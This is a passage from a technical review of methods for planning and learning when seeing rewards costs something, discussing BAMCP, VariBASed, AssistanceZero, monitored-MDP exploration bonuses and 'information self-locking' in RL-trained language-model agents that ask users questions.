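In the 15-round bandit with Beta(0.5, 0.5) priors, BAMCP needs about 28,800 independent returns per action to distinguish querying now from querying one round later. If both plans face the same success rates and the same random draws in each round, the variance of the difference between their returns falls from 50 to about 9.6, and about 5,500 pairs are enough, assuming perfect play after the query. This calculation is not from Solinas and colleagues. But pairing doesn't correct a biased value estimate, so the planner would still need leaf values that depend on the query's result.

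Training the embedding requires a simulator that reveals the true hidden state. An ARL planner could provide one, because it draws the reward function from its own prior in every simulation.

de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, also learn the belief, but their planner uses no tree. A recurrent network reads the history and outputs a simple distribution over possible environments. The planner starts several copies of the current hyperstate, lets each act according to the current policy, and updates each copy's belief with the network. After every step, it duplicates the promising copies and drops the poor ones, judging them by their rewards and a learned value function. Training then moves the policy towards the actions that the planner preferred.

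De Vries and colleagues tested the planner on two problems, finding good points of an unknown function and finding an unknown goal in a grid. In both, the agent saw its rewards for free. In the grid, performance improved as the planner went from 8 copies and one step of lookahead to 32 copies and four steps, but both numbers were raised together, so the test does not show which of them helped. For the unknown function, where the lookahead stayed at one step, more copies made performance slightly worse. The comparison agent, trained without planning, did not learn at all, so there was no working baseline.

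This method would need changes to handle paid queries. Its derivation assumes that rewards aren't random, but an ARL agent may have to learn from random rewards, such as coin flips. The method also looks ahead at most four steps, so the learned value function would have to capture nearly all the benefit of a query.

Chen and colleagues plan with an even simpler belief. They train several neural models of the environment on a fixed dataset and give each the same initial probability. After each transition, the planner multiplies each model's probability by the probability that the model gave to the observed next state and reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. In ARL, the planner would leave out the reward's probability when it hasn't queried the reward. Chen and colleagues report that their method outperformed the leading offline methods on twelve simulated robot tasks and three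 tasks of controlling a fusion reactor. None of these tasks involved paid feedback.

To avoid trusting inaccurate models, the planner subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the models disagree about an action's value. Chen and colleagues define this penalty to give every model equal weight, whatever its current probability. A query that showed which model was right would therefore leave the penalty unchanged, so the planner would miss part of the query's benefit and be less likely to buy it.

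Their convergence guarantee also depends on discounting. With enough simulations, the remaining error is at most γᵈ · ε, where γ is the discount factor, d is the search depth and ε is the largest error of the learned value function. When γ is below 1, searching deeper reduces the effect of a poor value function. The ARL problems in the earlier sections have no discounting, so γ is 1 and the bound does not shrink with depth. In the 15-round bandit, the value function would have to be accurate to well within 0.125.

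### Searching under uncertainty about a person's goal

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies learned tree search to an assistant that does not know what its user wants. The assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. The two share a reward of 1 for each correct change to the building and −1 for each wrong one.

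A single neural network takes the history as input and predicts the plan, the person's next action, the value of the situation and a good action for the assistant. The tree search uses the predicted plan to estimate rewards and the predicted human action to estimate what happens next. The network's predictions change as a simulated history grows, so they take the place of a belief update.

With a simulated person, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. The best agent that Laidlaw and colleagues trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that doesn't use search, built 7 per cent. They think PPO struggled because it had to learn to predict the plan and to act on the prediction at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Early in training, placing blocks usually lost points, so the agent learned to build almost nothing. An agent that learns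 to avoid queries before it can use the answers fails in a similar way.

The assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions alone. So most of the computation can happen before the agent starts work, which would suit problems where queries are cheap.

AssistanceZero has no paid questions. The assistant learns by watching the person build, at no extra cost. A question could be added as another action with a price, but the networks would then have to learn the value of asking. The networks in Schulze's thesis did not learn this reliably even on tiny problems.

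### Exploration bonuses for seeing a reward

Ordinary optimism never pays for a query because it attaches its bonus to the reward. Kazemipour and colleagues instead attached a bonus to the observation in their 2025 work on monitored MDPs, which can include a charge for making a reward visible. Their algorithm uses optimistic exploration both to make sure it observes the observable rewards and to find the policy with the best guaranteed return when some rewards stay invisible.

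This approach needs no prior or simulation of future beliefs, and it has a worst-case guarantee, but the agent may buy far more information than it can use. For example, a standard confidence bound requires about 185 observations to estimate a coin-like arm's success rate to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. At c = 0.5, that costs about 92 per arm. In the two-armed bandit with Beta(0.5, 0.5) priors, the Bayes-optimal agent queries only once at any horizon from 6 to 22 rounds. It accepts a substantial risk of choosing the wrong arm because too few rounds remain to justify reducing that risk, a factor that a rule based on accuracy alone cannot take into account.

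A fixed reward function makes the excess worse because old observations never go out of date. The value of another observation eventually falls below c, and a good agent stops querying. If the payout rates drifted, or if the agent had to pay to see its own changing state, each observation would lose value over time and regular checks could stay worthwhile indefinitely.

### A trained policy that stops learning from questions

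An agent can also skip planning and learn by trial and error when to ask. Language models that question a user over several turns often learn this way, from a single reward at the end of the conversation. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* that such training can raise the reward without improving the questions. The agent settles into asking questions that reveal little and making poor use of the answers, which they call information self-locking.

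Zou and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on two main test problems. In one, the model picks pairs of items for a simulated user to compare, and has to work out from the answers how much the user cares about each attribute. In the other, MediQ, it questions a simulated patient and chooses a diagnosis. They measured the quality of the questions separately from how well the model used the answers. In MediQ, for example, they counted the new clinical facts each question produced and checked whether the model's confidence moved towards the right diagnosis. During training, the reward rose and the model got a little better at using the answers, but its questions did not improve and sometimes got worse.

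To find out why, they kept the sequence of questions fixed and replaced only the model's belief updates, using either a hand-written rule or a stronger model to process the answers. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with high rewards. With the model's own updates, the correlation was weak, so training did little to reinforce good questions.

In another test, replacing every answer from the patient with "Unknown" lowered the untrained model's score by 10.75 points, from 41.25 to 30.5, and the trained model's by 5.5, from 61 to 55.5. The trained model's smaller drop fits the idea that training made it rely less on answers. It could also mean that the trained model had become better at diagnosing from the initial description and had less left to learn from the answers. The stagnating quality of its questions is stronger evidence for self-locking.

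Zou and colleagues also describe the problem mathematically. Let I be how much a perfect Bayesian would learn from the agent's questions, and C how much the agent's own belief moves towards the truth. For a small training step of size η, they derive approximately

improvement in I ≤ η · k₁ · C

improvement in C ≤ η · (k₂ · I + k₃ · C)

where k₁, k₂ and k₃ are positive constants. If the agent hardly uses answers, C is small and its questions can improve only slowly. If its questions are also poor, I is small too, and neither skill gets much of a push. The result applies only when both are already low, and one of its assumptions is that the agent's ability to use answers limits how much it absorbs, so part of the conclusion is built in.

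The cause is much like the circular problem that keeps BAMCP from querying. In both cases, a query gets credit only if later behaviour uses the answer, but the component that should use the answer can improve only if the agent queries. Zou and colleagues changed the component that processes the answers, which has the same effect as letting rollouts learn from simulated queries in BAMCP++.

The match is only partial. BAMCP's real belief follows Bayes' rule exactly, and only its rollouts ignore the answers, so more simulations eventually correct the error. In the language models, the belief itself is poor. Training methods that sample a group of conversations for each task showed the same self-locking, which suggests that more sampling alone may not be enough. The main experiments also didn't penalize questions, so a question whose answer goes unused earns roughly no credit, whereas in BAMCP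 it lowers the return by c. Adding a penalty would probably make the trained agents stop asking questions sooner.

As a remedy, Zou and colleagues label individual steps as good or bad, for example by whether a question brought new evidence, and shift credit from the bad steps to the good ones within each conversation. The score rose from 18.3 to 80.3 on a version of the preference task in which each question covers three attributes, and from 21.3 to 42.3 on a hard troubleshooting task. When they flipped half the labels at random, the preference score still rose to 30.3, although under their theory, random labels should not help. Some of the gain may therefore be variation between training runs.

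These labels reward a question for being informative, regardless of how useful the answer is. In Late Fork, an ARL agent trained with them would get credit for querying the unavoidable actions, and would pay c for each query until it had nothing left to learn about those actions.
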